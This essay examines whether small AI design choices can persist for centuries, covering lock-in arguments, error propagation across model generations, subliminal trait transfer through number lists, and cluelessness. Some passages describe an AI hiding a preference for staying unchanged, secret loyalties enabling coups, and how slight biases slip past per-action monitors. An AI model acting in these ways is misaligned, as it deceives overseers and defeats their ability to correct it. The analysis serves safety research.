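If an effect has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If the yearly chance of ending is 0.01 per cent, its chance of lasting that long is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

| Yearly chance that the effect ends | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
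| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In the earlier invented example, the sentence about professional help had a 0.1 chance of mattering for a thousand years if developers kept it and it spread. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.23 per cent a year that it would stop mattering, which would be very low for anything an AI company has done so far.

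Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* includes a rate like this in a model of whether it is worth trying to improve the distant future. The rate, *r*, covers both events that undo an act's effect and events that would have produced the same result without the act, since the act makes no difference after either. For example, suppose that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a government repeals a legal protection and a 0.2 per cent chance that people would have adopted it without the original law. The combined rate is about 0.3 per cent a year, and the chance that the original law still makes a difference after 1,000 years is about 5 per cent.

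Tarsney compares two ways for a charity to spend $1 million. Funding public health programmes in poor countries would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life in total. He cautiously assumes that trying to reduce the risk of human extinction would raise the chance that civilisation exists in a thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion.

If people never leave the solar system, he values civilisation at 6 billion healthy years per calendar year. The second grant would add 6 billion × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 0.00012 healthy years, for every year its effect lasts. At a constant rate *r*, an effect lasts 1/*r* years on average. To match the public health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years, which requires *r* to be below about 0.000000012 a year.

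If people settle other stars, the threshold is much easier to meet, at about 0.000135 a year, which means the effect lasts 7,400 years on average. Tarsney assumes that settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, so the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. When value grows with *t*³ and the chance that the effect survives *t* years is e^(−*rt*), the total value is proportional to 1/*r*⁴. Cutting *r* from 0.0001 to 0.00001 therefore makes the grant about 10,000 times as valuable.

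Both thresholds depend on other guesses, which Tarsney deliberately made unfavourable to acting for the far future. If the effect on extinction risk is bigger and the solar system holds a hundred times as much value, the threshold without space settlement rises to about 0.6 per cent a year. He also starts his calculation a thousand years from now and includes everything that might go wrong before then in the 2 in 100 trillion.

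Tarsney thinks *r* may be significantly higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, because people can more easily reverse such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. Changing a sentence in a behaviour document is a change of this kind. Some effects last a very long time, but often because they are trivial. He points out that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it would probably still be there in a million years.

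Nobody knows the yearly risk that an AI system's values will be lost, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year. The values would have about a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years at the higher risk and a 90 per cent chance at the lower, which gives an overall chance of about 45 per cent. Using the average risk of about 0.5 per cent would instead give a chance of less than 1 per cent. Nearly all of the 45 per cent comes from the possibility that the risk is low, so the estimate depends mostly on how likely that is.

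### Why AI might lower the rate

*AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which Forethought summarises, gives the main argument that AI could make the rate very low. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a particular constitution for ever. It would first train an AGI that understood the constitution and aimed to enforce it. It would then put this system in charge of the police and the army, or design every police and military machine to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the system's weights in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Because the enforcing systems would keep learning, the dominant power would occasionally reload the original to check that their goals had not drifted. Forethought compares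 reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagreed about what their constitution meant.

Earlier rulers had to rely on successors who learned the rules second-hand and had purposes of their own. Copying an AI system exactly removes that source of change, but it also preserves every mistake in the original. If the first system had an odd habit of putting its own protection ahead of the user's interests, later checks that compare each new system with the first would not remove it. This is probably the clearest way for a minor training decision to last a thousand years, but the decision would have to affect the particular system that somebody later chooses to copy.

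Forethought describes several other ways that people might gain more control over the future. Death has always limited how long one person could impose their values, but an AI system doesn't age. In one of the essay's examples, Stalin trains a close imitation of himself in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. People who can design the next generation could choose successors who agree with them, and a dictator could design citizens who never want to rebel and so don't need to be spied on. People might also learn to alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their belief in a religion or a party.

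Whoever was in control might also face fewer disruptions. New technologies have often upset the existing order, but they would stop doing so once there was almost nothing left to discover. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes and natural disasters. A single world power would have no foreign rivals, and if defence became much easier than attack, several powers could keep what they had indefinitely. Forethought thinks defence might be that much easier in distant star systems, in which case the first groups to reach them could hold them for as long as they liked.

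A small change made now would then have to survive only until the risk fell. Suppose the yearly risk of losing the change is 1 per cent for the next 50 years and 0.001 per cent after that. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 60 per cent. If the risk fell only after 300 years, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

People in power might themselves reduce their yearly risk of losing it. In one essay, Forethought imagines a world government that can probably hold on for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, uses those to secure another 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period has a 90 per cent chance of success. The government would pass 1,000 years after seven successes in a row, which has a chance of 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. If each period lasted only 10 years, reaching 1,000 years would take 100 successes in a row, and the chance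 of that is about 0.003 per cent.

A government with a 10 per cent chance of failing in each period will eventually fail, even if each period is twice as long as the last. It has a chance of lasting for ever only if the risk per period shrinks fast enough. If the risk halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of never failing is about 81 per cent.

Forethought thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have had an influence that lasted long enough for AI to preserve it. Their constitution helped certain liberal values last, in modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States leads in AI and builds institutions that enforce those values, they could last far longer, even though nobody in 1787 could have planned for AI.

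MacAskill, who wrote the essay, estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the long-run future will turn out either well or badly, and the chances today are even, a fall of a third would mean that a well-informed observer in 2100 could be about 79 per cent sure which it would be. MacAskill expects most of the fall to come from events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The estimate of a third is his personal judgement of how much events this century will settle, and they could settle a great deal without any small technical choice playing a part.

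### Past upheaval, rivals and changes of mind

History is the obvious reason to doubt that later AI systems would preserve a small change over the long run. Writing, professional bureaucracies and secret police all made rulers more secure, but their regimes still fell. Forethought replies that the causes of past upheaval may be coming to an end. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on mechanisms that nobody has ever seen at work.

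The long life of the US constitution is weaker evidence than it looks. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 250 years. Of the many constitutions written, a few would last that long by luck, and we would pick those as examples.

Forethought lists religious and political purges as evidence that people in power usually try to entrench their views. Some worked. Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Others failed quickly. Mary I had English Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. The list is good evidence that people will use AI to entrench themselves if they can, but not that they will succeed.

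They would also need to gain control first. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, lists ways in which AI could help somebody stage a coup, including better surveillance and systems with secret loyalties, which are hidden goals of helping a particular person or group. A secret loyalty could count as a small technical change here, since a few people with access to a company's training data might be able to add it. The essay describes the threat as convincing but says that researchers have done little empirical work on it.

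Without a single dominant power, rivalry could break up any fixed arrangement. Dafoe's mechanism suggests that a country tied to an old constitution would lose ground to one that adapted. Forethought replies that a small lead in AI could grow into complete dominance. If no country became dominant, rivals might still sign treaties that AI systems enforce, because both sides would gain from avoiding war. Such a treaty would work only if each country could verify that the other's police and military AI systems had the goal of obeying it. This would require reading a system's goals from its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably.

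Defence has also never kept its advantage for long. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. Forethought suggests that the advantage could become permanent if defenders still held it once there were no new weapons left to invent. That seems possible, but a small change would first have to survive a great deal of military competition.

People in power can also change their minds. A dictator might reconsider after fifty years, or decide to give up power. Forethought concedes this, and counts a situation as lock-in if the people in control could change course but never do. It expects them to keep control because they fear what would replace them. For example, a democracy and a fascist government might each bind their successors for fear that the other system would take over.

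An AGI that never changed would still have to interpret its instructions. A rule against killing people doesn't specify whether deleting a digital copy of somebody counts as killing, and the people who wrote the rule might have disagreed about that or never thought about it. If the enforcers reloaded the original system, it would probably give the same answer each time, but the answer would come from dispositions its developers may have given it by accident. Even if the constitution were perfectly preserved, the details of one model's training could therefore matter more than the constitution's text.

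### When each generation helps to build the next

Developers would probably go through many generations of AI before anybody could create such a system, and an exact copy of today's models is unlikely to end up running anything. Models already help to build their successors, as Claude does when it produces and ranks training material, so a habit in one version could affect what the next one learns.

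AI's share of this work is growing quickly. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or the one below it, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

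Anthropic based these figures on its own records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The figures measure only how much of the work Claude does, so a new model could still get a great deal of its character from the old one, or very little.

The long-run size of a small error depends mainly on whether each generation of AI systems shrinks or enlarges it. An error multiplied by 0.8 in each generation falls to about 11% of its original size after ten generations, while one multiplied by 1.2 grows to about 6.2 times its original size. A modest difference in how carefully people check each model could therefore determine whether an early mistake disappears or comes to dominate.

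Each generation of AI systems may also add new errors. Suppose each generation keeps 80% of the error it inherits and adds one unit of its own. The total then settles at 5 units, whatever the starting error. The first developer's mistake eventually has almost no effect on the total, but later systems still contain the errors added since.

Errors might also shrink if they start below a certain size and grow if they start above it. Suppose, for example, that each generation squares the error, which puts the dividing line at 1. After five generations, an error of 0.9 would shrink to about 0.03 and an error of 1.1 would grow to about 21. A small change near the line would decide the outcome, as the starting value did on the curve with two lowest points, but the same change far from the line would hardly matter.

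The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that later AI systems could correct early flaws if the first systems are roughly corrigible. A corrigible system helps people understand and correct it, even when they want to change its goals. Such a system, he argues, would point out its own flaws and try to make its successor correctable too. Each generation could then be more corrigible than the last, so developers wouldn't have to get everything right at the start. They would only need to make the first systems corrigible enough for this process to begin.

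Yudkowsky is far less hopeful about small errors. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he argued that a future missing just one of the many parts of human value could be worth almost nothing. A powerful system that had every human value except our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with a single pleasant experience, repeated for ever.

Both could be right, because Christiano is describing how errors change over time and Yudkowsky is describing how much harm an error does. Suppose the first system has an error of 10 units, and an error above 1 would be disastrous in a system with permanent control. If each generation multiplies the error by 0.8, it takes 11 generations to fall below 1. If somebody hands over permanent control after five generations, the error is still about 3.3, and the result is disastrous. If values are fragile, the most useful small changes may be those that keep systems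 correctable for longer.

Christiano's argument is strongest for errors that don't make a system less willing to accept correction, such as poor judgement about medicine. But a system with a slight preference for staying as it is has a reason to hide that preference and pass it on to later systems, so this error could grow while others shrank. Correction also requires overseers to notice errors, which gets harder as AI does more of the work and fewer people follow the details.

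Correction would remove good accidents as well as bad ones. Suppose a lucky random seed made one model unusually honest, and nobody knew why. If developers trained the next model to match their behaviour document, its honesty would return to the level the document described. But if they had written the higher standard of honesty into the document, correction would restore it whenever it began to fade. A change to the standard that people use for correction therefore seems much more likely to last than a change to a single model, even if both look equally small at the time. This is a reason to take the sentence about professional help more seriously than most training settings, for as long as developers keep it and train on it.

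### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Developers can only correct what they notice, and a model can sometimes pass on a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. Cloud's team told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it sometimes said that the cat was its favourite animal.

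The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 series and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. If it were common, a trait could pass through many generations of models without anyone seeing it in the training data, because a developer who checked every example would find only numbers.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with publicly available weights, with 10,000 lists of numbers in each dataset. Like Cloud's team, they used a low-compute fine-tuning method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the addition's capacity. The students picked up the trait only at some ranks. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared.

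The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before any training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. These are the figures after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, at the rank that worked best with Qwen's standard prompt:

| Prompt during training | Prompt during the test | Answers naming the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen prompt | Standard Qwen prompt | 50.4% |
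| Standard Qwen prompt | None | 12.9% |
| Prompt calling the model ChatGPT | Same ChatGPT prompt | 95.7% |
| Prompt calling the model ChatGPT | Standard Qwen prompt | 0.7% |

The name in the prompt seems to have triggered the effect. When the researchers turned off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect went away. Telling the model in both training and testing that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, often made the effect stronger. At rank 16, this raised the share of answers naming the wolf from 22.0 to 75.8 per cent.

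These results make it less likely that traits pass unnoticed from one major model to the next. A company presumably adjusts all the weights when it trains a new flagship model, and the same prompt is unlikely to stay in use for many generations of models. A trait with a 50 per cent chance of passing to each new model would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing to ten in a row. Still, OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't determine why the effect is so reliable in OpenAI's models. They found no sign of it in Meta's Llama 3.1.

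In these tests, two small technical details, the rank and the prompt, determined whether the student had its teacher's obsession or no trace of it. A developer chooses the rank to save money and the prompt to give the product a name, without thinking about what the student will inherit.

Models can influence their successors in more ordinary ways too, by writing training examples, ranking answers and designing tests. This material is readable, but there is already far too much for people to read it all. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000.

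A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which only about 50 reached a person. Mint reports that Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch gradual changes across many agents as well as immediate threats. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to its employees'.

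Monitoring of this kind is better suited to catching forbidden actions than slight preferences. Suppose that Claude, when choosing between acceptable answers while ranking training examples for its successor, picked the more cautious one 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. No single choice would look wrong, so a monitor that read them one at a time would have nothing to flag. A researcher who thought to test for this particular bias would have a good chance of detecting it with about 20,000 comparisons, which Anthropic's agents could produce very quickly.

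## Why the effects are hard to foresee and the claim hard to test

A researcher who found this slight bias towards caution would still have to decide whether to remove it. More cautious successors might prevent accidents, or they might lead people to switch to less cautious systems from another company. No experiment could compare the next five centuries with and without the bias. The third view, that nobody can tell which small changes will matter or in which direction, starts from this difficulty.

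### Lenman's bandit

The philosopher James Lenman put the problem in its best-known form in 2000, as an objection to consequentialism, the theory that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and nobody alive at the time could have known that she would be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Many important acts have hidden consequences like this, because anything that affects who has children also affects who exists in every later generation. Lenman concluded that consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right.

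The problem also arises with everyday acts. Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child one of them conceives that day. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a result of the help.

The number of people whose existence depends on the act will probably grow with each generation, so such effects may not fade, as some philosophers have hoped they would. The good and bad effects may not cancel out either, though others have hoped so. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 unit and has 10,000 hidden effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their total is typically about 80 units, positive or negative, because such a sum grows with the square root of the number of effects. The chance that helping turns out better than not helping is therefore only 50.4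 per cent.

The expected value of helping is still 1, because each hidden effect is as likely to be good as bad and so adds nothing on average to the visible benefit. Greaves therefore thinks people can act on expected value even though they can't know how any act will turn out.

Lenman objected to this reply too, because it treats two possibilities as equally likely merely because we have no evidence favouring either, and that principle leads to contradictions. If all you know is that somebody will pick a book with a plain cover, the chance that it is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if you list ten colours. Greaves answers that the contradiction rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which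 leaving her at the kerb does. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's article, argues that consequentialists don't need the principle, because saving a child has an expected value of one life saved and mere ignorance of the distant future gives no reason to revise that figure.

Lenman also thought a visible benefit would carry very little weight beside so much ignorance. He imagined someone choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings and knowing only that one would break a dog's leg. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) offer the reply that ignorance of everything else is no reason to give less weight to what we do know. They also raise the possibility that the Holocaust would have happened without Hitler. People who believe that larger forces shape history would likewise say that the bandit's mercy mattered less if other causes would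 have led to much the same catastrophe.

### Random seeds and bednets

Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it gives us no reason to worry. Choosing a random seed for training an AI model is a good example. Seeds made a large difference to how copies of BERT handled unfamiliar sentences, so choosing seed 42 instead of 41 could conceivably alter the long run. But any story in which 41 leads to disaster is equally plausible with 42, so a developer need not worry about which to pick.

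In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect one option to have better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators recommend it mainly because the nets prevent young children from dying. But saving children also affects the size of the population, since they may later have children and since parents may have fewer babies when more survive. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and the effect on population could outweigh the benefit to the children saved. Citizens might also be less likely to demand health care from their governments when outsiders fund it.

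Unlike the stories about the old lady, the arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few aren't mirror images of each other. The odds therefore don't become even just because neither argument is clearly stronger. Most sentences in an AI system's behaviour document seem more like the bednets than the random seed, because their authors have reasons for writing them and critics have different reasons for objecting.

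### A rule with effects in both directions

Suppose a developer adds a rule that its AI system should explain the arguments on contested moral questions but never give its own opinion. The rule could do a lot of good over the long run by helping to preserve disagreement, which people have often needed to notice a moral mistake. Without it, hundreds of millions of people might hear the same opinions from one company's product and gradually come to share them. If some of those opinions were mistaken, fewer people would be left to object.

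But it could also do harm. People who always get a balanced list might come to think of ethics as a matter of taste. Many opponents of slavery changed minds by saying it was wrong, and a list of arguments on each side might have made slavery look more respectable. Users who want an answer could also switch to a system with worse judgement and fewer scruples. All of these effects are plausible, and they could happen at once.

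Suppose the lasting effect is worth +10 if the good effects prove stronger and −6 if the bad ones do. The rule has a positive expected value if the chance of the good outcome is above 37.5 per cent. A 60 per cent chance gives an expected value of +3.6, and a 20 per cent chance gives −2.8. Both estimates of the chance seem reasonable. A benefit of 0.1 to today's users is much easier to measure, but it is too small to change whether either expected value is positive or negative.

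Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should keep the whole range of probabilities, here from 20 to 60 per cent, rather than choose one. It is then unclear what the person may do. On a lenient standard, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so the developer may either add the rule or leave it out. On a strict standard, an option is acceptable only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, which rules out both options even though the developer has to take one of them. A third standard gives no definite answer.

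A sceptic would tell the developer to settle on one number and act on it, and Greaves accepts that this may ultimately be correct. But a colleague who settled on a different number might make the opposite choice, and neither would be mistaken. If companies decide on such rules this way, a rule could have a very large long-run effect whose direction depends on who happened to write it.

### Changes whose direction is easier to predict

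Forethought replies that some lasting effects do have a predictable direction. It argues, for example, that people who manage to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to listen to an opposing argument, and so is less likely to correct a moral mistake. If this is right, a rule that makes an AI system refuse to help with a coup probably improves the long-run future, and the developer can judge this without forecasting the next thousand years.

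Forethought disputes the view that only preventing human extinction has predictable long-run effects, because that view depends on similar judgements. It estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, the chance of another species eventually building a civilisation would be more than half. If none did, the chance of aliens settling our part of the universe would be about half. If both chances were exactly half, this part of the universe would have only a one-in-four chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction would therefore mainly affect who lives here, and anyone who thinks it worthwhile must believe that a human civilisation would be at least roughly as good as its replacements. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation behind too. Anyone confident that this civilisation would be worse can't consistently say that it is impossible to compare a future dominated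 by the United States with one dominated by China.

This reply works against people who make an exception for extinction or AI takeover, but not against someone who claims to be clueless about those too. It also shows that judgements about long-run value are hard to avoid, but not that they are reliable.

Even the rule about coups could have bad effects. An AI system that refused to help anyone seize power illegally would also refuse to help overthrow a dictator. The armed forces might reject the system, as they did in MacAskill and Davidson's scenario. These objections seem weaker than the case for the rule, because preventing a dictatorship is usually easier than removing one, but a developer would have to consider them.

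Making an effect last can also change whether it is good. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older scientists die and a new generation with better ideas takes over. Forethought thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, a developer who gave all later AI systems today's best values might prevent them from discovering what is wrong with those values. A small change could therefore have good effects for fifty years and bad ones from then on, because it lasted.

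### What a medieval expert could have predicted

The American government created an Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972 to advise Congress on the likely effects of new technology. The following year Lynn White, the historian who had linked the stirrup to feudalism, asked in an address to the American Historical Association how well such an office would have done in the Middle Ages. *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (White, 1974) concludes that the office would usually have failed.

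Gunpowder artillery appeared in Florence in 1326. The trebuchet, which threw stones using a large counterweight, could hit the same part of a wall repeatedly. Early cannon were costly and slow, and could rarely hit the same spot twice. Any rational report over the next century would have recommended keeping the trebuchet, but European armies had practically abandoned it by about 1400. White thinks this was probably because cannon made a splendid noise and showed off their owners' wealth. Cannon became as effective as trebuchets only decades later.

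The effects of the spinning wheel, which reached Europe in the thirteenth century, were even harder to predict. The wheel made thread cheaper, so people bought more linen and threw away more linen rags, the best material for making paper. A clever merchant might have foreseen this. A large Bible on parchment took the skins of 200 to 300 sheep or calves, and by 1280 paper in Bologna cost a sixth as much as parchment. Once books were made of paper, most of their cost was the scribe's wages, so people had a strong reason to look for a mechanical way of writing. White doubts that anybody in the thirteenth century could have foreseen the printing press.

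Eyeglasses, invented near Pisa or Lucca in the 1280s, are a more encouraging case. An expert could have predicted that they would let older men work for longer, delaying younger men's promotions. Promotions instead came faster, because the Black Death and other disasters killed so many people. The expert would still have been right about the effect of glasses. White treats the prediction as overturned by later events, but by his own account promotions were slower than they would have been without glasses, and the deaths hid this. A developer choosing whether to add a sentence needs to predict the difference it will make, which can be easier than predicting what the world will be like.

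Some of White's other examples are as speculative as his stirrup thesis. He suggests that buttons, knitted clothes and better heating kept more small children alive, and that parents then let themselves become more attached to them. His address is therefore better evidence that people at the time couldn't have foreseen such effects than that the inventions caused them. He also thought historians could suggest questions that people assessing technology tend to overlook, but couldn't answer specific questions about a new technology, because history deals with "nonrepetitive events".

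### Why history makes a poor test

To find out what the spinning wheel did to European culture, a historian would need a second Europe without spinning wheels. Finding out what a sentence in a behaviour document did would likewise require a second world without that sentence. It may not even make sense to ask exactly what would have happened without it. Greaves assumes for simplicity that the world is deterministic, so that each precisely described act leads to one particular future. Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, calls the foundations of a moral theory that judges acts by their actual consequences "highly dubious", and considers whether probabilities could replace them. If they did, the question would be how much the sentence changed the chances of different futures, but an observer would see only one of those futures, however long they watched.

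Historical examples are also a biased sample. White says he selected his cases "not at random", but to illustrate different kinds of complexity. Suppose engineers made 10,000 small choices in some century, and ten of them transformed a society. If historians wrote about eight of those ten and 20 of the others, 29 per cent of the recorded choices would have transformed a society, compared with 0.1 per cent of all the choices made. Kelly's statistical checks on persistence studies can't correct this bias, because they apply only to collected data.

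It is also hard to establish whether a change was small. Judging a choice by how it looked at the time requires a record from then, such as OpenAI's expectation that its flattering update to GPT-4o would be fairly subtle. Without one, people judge size when they already know the effects. The chimney seems a modest invention compared with the loss of contact between social classes that White partly blames on it, but the first lords who built one may have considered it a major project.

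Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts' judgements of how easily history could have gone differently depend partly on their theories and habits of thought. They studied people who followed world politics professionally, measuring how strongly they believed in general laws of politics, such as the claim that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace, and how much they preferred definite explanations to open questions. They also asked about near misses, cases in which a small difference might have sent history in another direction. Experts who believed strongly in a law, and those who preferred definite explanations, were more likely to reject near misses that would have changed an outcome they thought they could already explain.

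This result is a correlation, so it doesn't show who was right. If deterrence does keep the peace, an expert who believes in it has good reason to doubt that the Cold War nearly became a nuclear war. But the correlation does mean that when a determinist says Petrov's decision probably made no difference, that judgement may come from their theory, so it can't be treated as independent evidence for the theory.

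The researchers also ran experiments, which revealed the opposite mistake. In one, experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and judged how likely a peaceful or a more violent ending had been as the days went by. Some first divided the violent endings into specific kinds, for instance by whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons, and these experts gave the violent endings a higher total probability than the others did. In an invented case, an expert might give peace a 75 per cent chance and war 25 per cent, then give each of four kinds of war 10 per cent, for a total of 115 per cent.

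Tetlock and Lebow conclude that imagining alternatives can help experts question their theories, but that the more effort they put into it, the more likely they are to give too many scenarios too much probability. This is a reason to be careful with MacAskill and Davidson's stories about generals and presidents. Each story makes it easier to imagine one way an AI system's character could change the future, and after imagining four of them, a reader may overestimate the chance that any will happen.

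Better historical judgement still wouldn't be enough to test the claim itself, because the effect is supposed to last longer than any study. Suppose researchers followed 100 design choices for ten years and found that none of their effects had faded. They could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly chance of fading above about 0.3 per cent. If the chance were 0.3 per cent, few effects would last a thousand years. To rule out rates above 0.01 per cent, they would have to follow 300 choices for a century. Even then, the rate might change after the study, and Forethought expects AI to change it.

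### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria from an earlier point, which historians can't do with human history. In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski put bacteria from a single strain of *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks of the same sugar solution. Each day his laboratory moved 1 per cent of every population to a fresh flask, and every 500 generations it froze a sample of each. Researchers can revive these samples to restart any population and see whether it develops in the same way.

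All twelve populations changed in many of the same ways, such as growing faster in the solution than their ancestor and developing larger cells. The solution also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. But after about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate and became much more numerous. The other eleven had still not begun to feed on it tens of thousands of generations later.

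The change might have required a very rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or something earlier in that population's history might have made the change possible. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this by restarting 72 populations from frozen samples of different ages. If only a rare mutation was needed, the old samples should have been as likely to produce the change as the recent ones. Four of the 72 populations evolved the ability to use citrate, all from late samples. In two larger sets of restarts, no sample from before about generation 20,000 produced the ability.

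So at least one earlier mutation had prepared the way, although a biologist watching the flask at the time would have had no reason to think it important. The experiment is one of the best demonstrations that a small change can decide what becomes possible much later. It also supports the third view, because the researchers learned of the earlier mutation's role only by going back and repeating the history.

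In another experiment, Michael Travisano, Lenski and two colleagues took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations, started three new populations from each, and fed all 36 a different sugar, maltose. At first the bacteria differed greatly in how well they grew on it. After another 1,000 generations those differences had mostly disappeared, but cell size, which mattered less for growth, still depended more on which flask the bacteria had come from. We would expect this pattern from the simple model of competition between two designs.

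AI companies can copy one another because they hire each other's staff and study each other's products, whereas Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria evolved separately. The AI industry is therefore more like a single population than twelve independent ones. However, developers can save a model's weights at any stage and restart training from there, much as Lenski could restart evolution from frozen samples.

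### Partial tests of each link

No feasible experiment covers the whole chain from a sentence to a civilisation, but researchers could test the links separately.

To test effects on behaviour, a developer could train many small models on its full behaviour document and add one sentence in half of the runs. This would test the disputed claim more directly than existing training experiments do. The researchers should write down beforehand what they expect the sentence to do, and test the models in both ordinary and unfamiliar situations. If the sentence's effect could not be distinguished from the variation between seeds, even across hundreds of runs, this would count against the idea that a developer can steer the future with a single sentence. A large effect in unfamiliar situations would count in favour of that idea, and a large effect in a direction nobody had predicted would support the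 third view. None of these results would count against the view that competition later cancels such changes.

Uptake is harder to test in a laboratory, so a company could introduce the sentence for some randomly chosen users. For the rule about recommending professional help, if 10 per cent of users who discuss a serious emotional problem normally seek help within three months, and the rule raises this to 11 per cent, a trial would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large company could easily find that many, though it would need their consent and a way to stop the trial if the rule did harm.

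After six months, the company could remove the rule for half of the people who had been using it. If those who lost it turned it back on or complained, while people who had never had it showed no interest, this would be evidence that early products shape what users expect, and against the view that users' existing demands determine how AI systems behave. If both groups soon asked for the same thing, the determinist would have the better explanation. Because people also influence one another, a more ambitious trial would assign whole communities to different versions, much as Music Lab placed its listeners in separate worlds. It would need many communities, because each would count as a single case.

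To study persistence, researchers could build families of models in which each generation writes and ranks some of the training material for the next. They would give half of the families a harmless quirk in the first generation, such as a slight preference for cautious answers, and treat all the families alike after that. If the quirk shrank in every family, whatever its initial size, this would count against the claim that later systems preserve early accidents. A quirk that lasted or grew despite developers' usual corrections would count against the claim that such effects always disappear. The researchers could also restart a family from an earlier generation, as Blount and his colleagues did, to find out when the quirk became difficult to remove. Ten generations of small models would take months, and the results would provide little evidence about what people with military power might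 do to preserve a system they liked.

Researchers could study effects over a longer period by looking at past decisions, if they chose them without knowing how they turned out. The archives of internet standards and open-source software contain thousands of proposals, including many that came to nothing. Researchers could draw 500 at random from the 1990s and ask engineers to rate how minor each looked, using only documents from the time. A second team, which hadn't seen the ratings, would then trace what happened to each proposal over the next 20 years and judge whether a similar design would probably have appeared anyway.

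If none of the choices that looked minor had a large and lasting effect, this would count against the view that small changes are often decisive. But even with 500 such choices, it would rule out only rates above about 0.6 per cent, so people who think that one small change in a thousand is decisive could accept the result without changing their minds. A handful of clear cases of minor choices with large and lasting effects would be much harder for a strict determinist to explain, especially if other designs had been available and had worked equally well.

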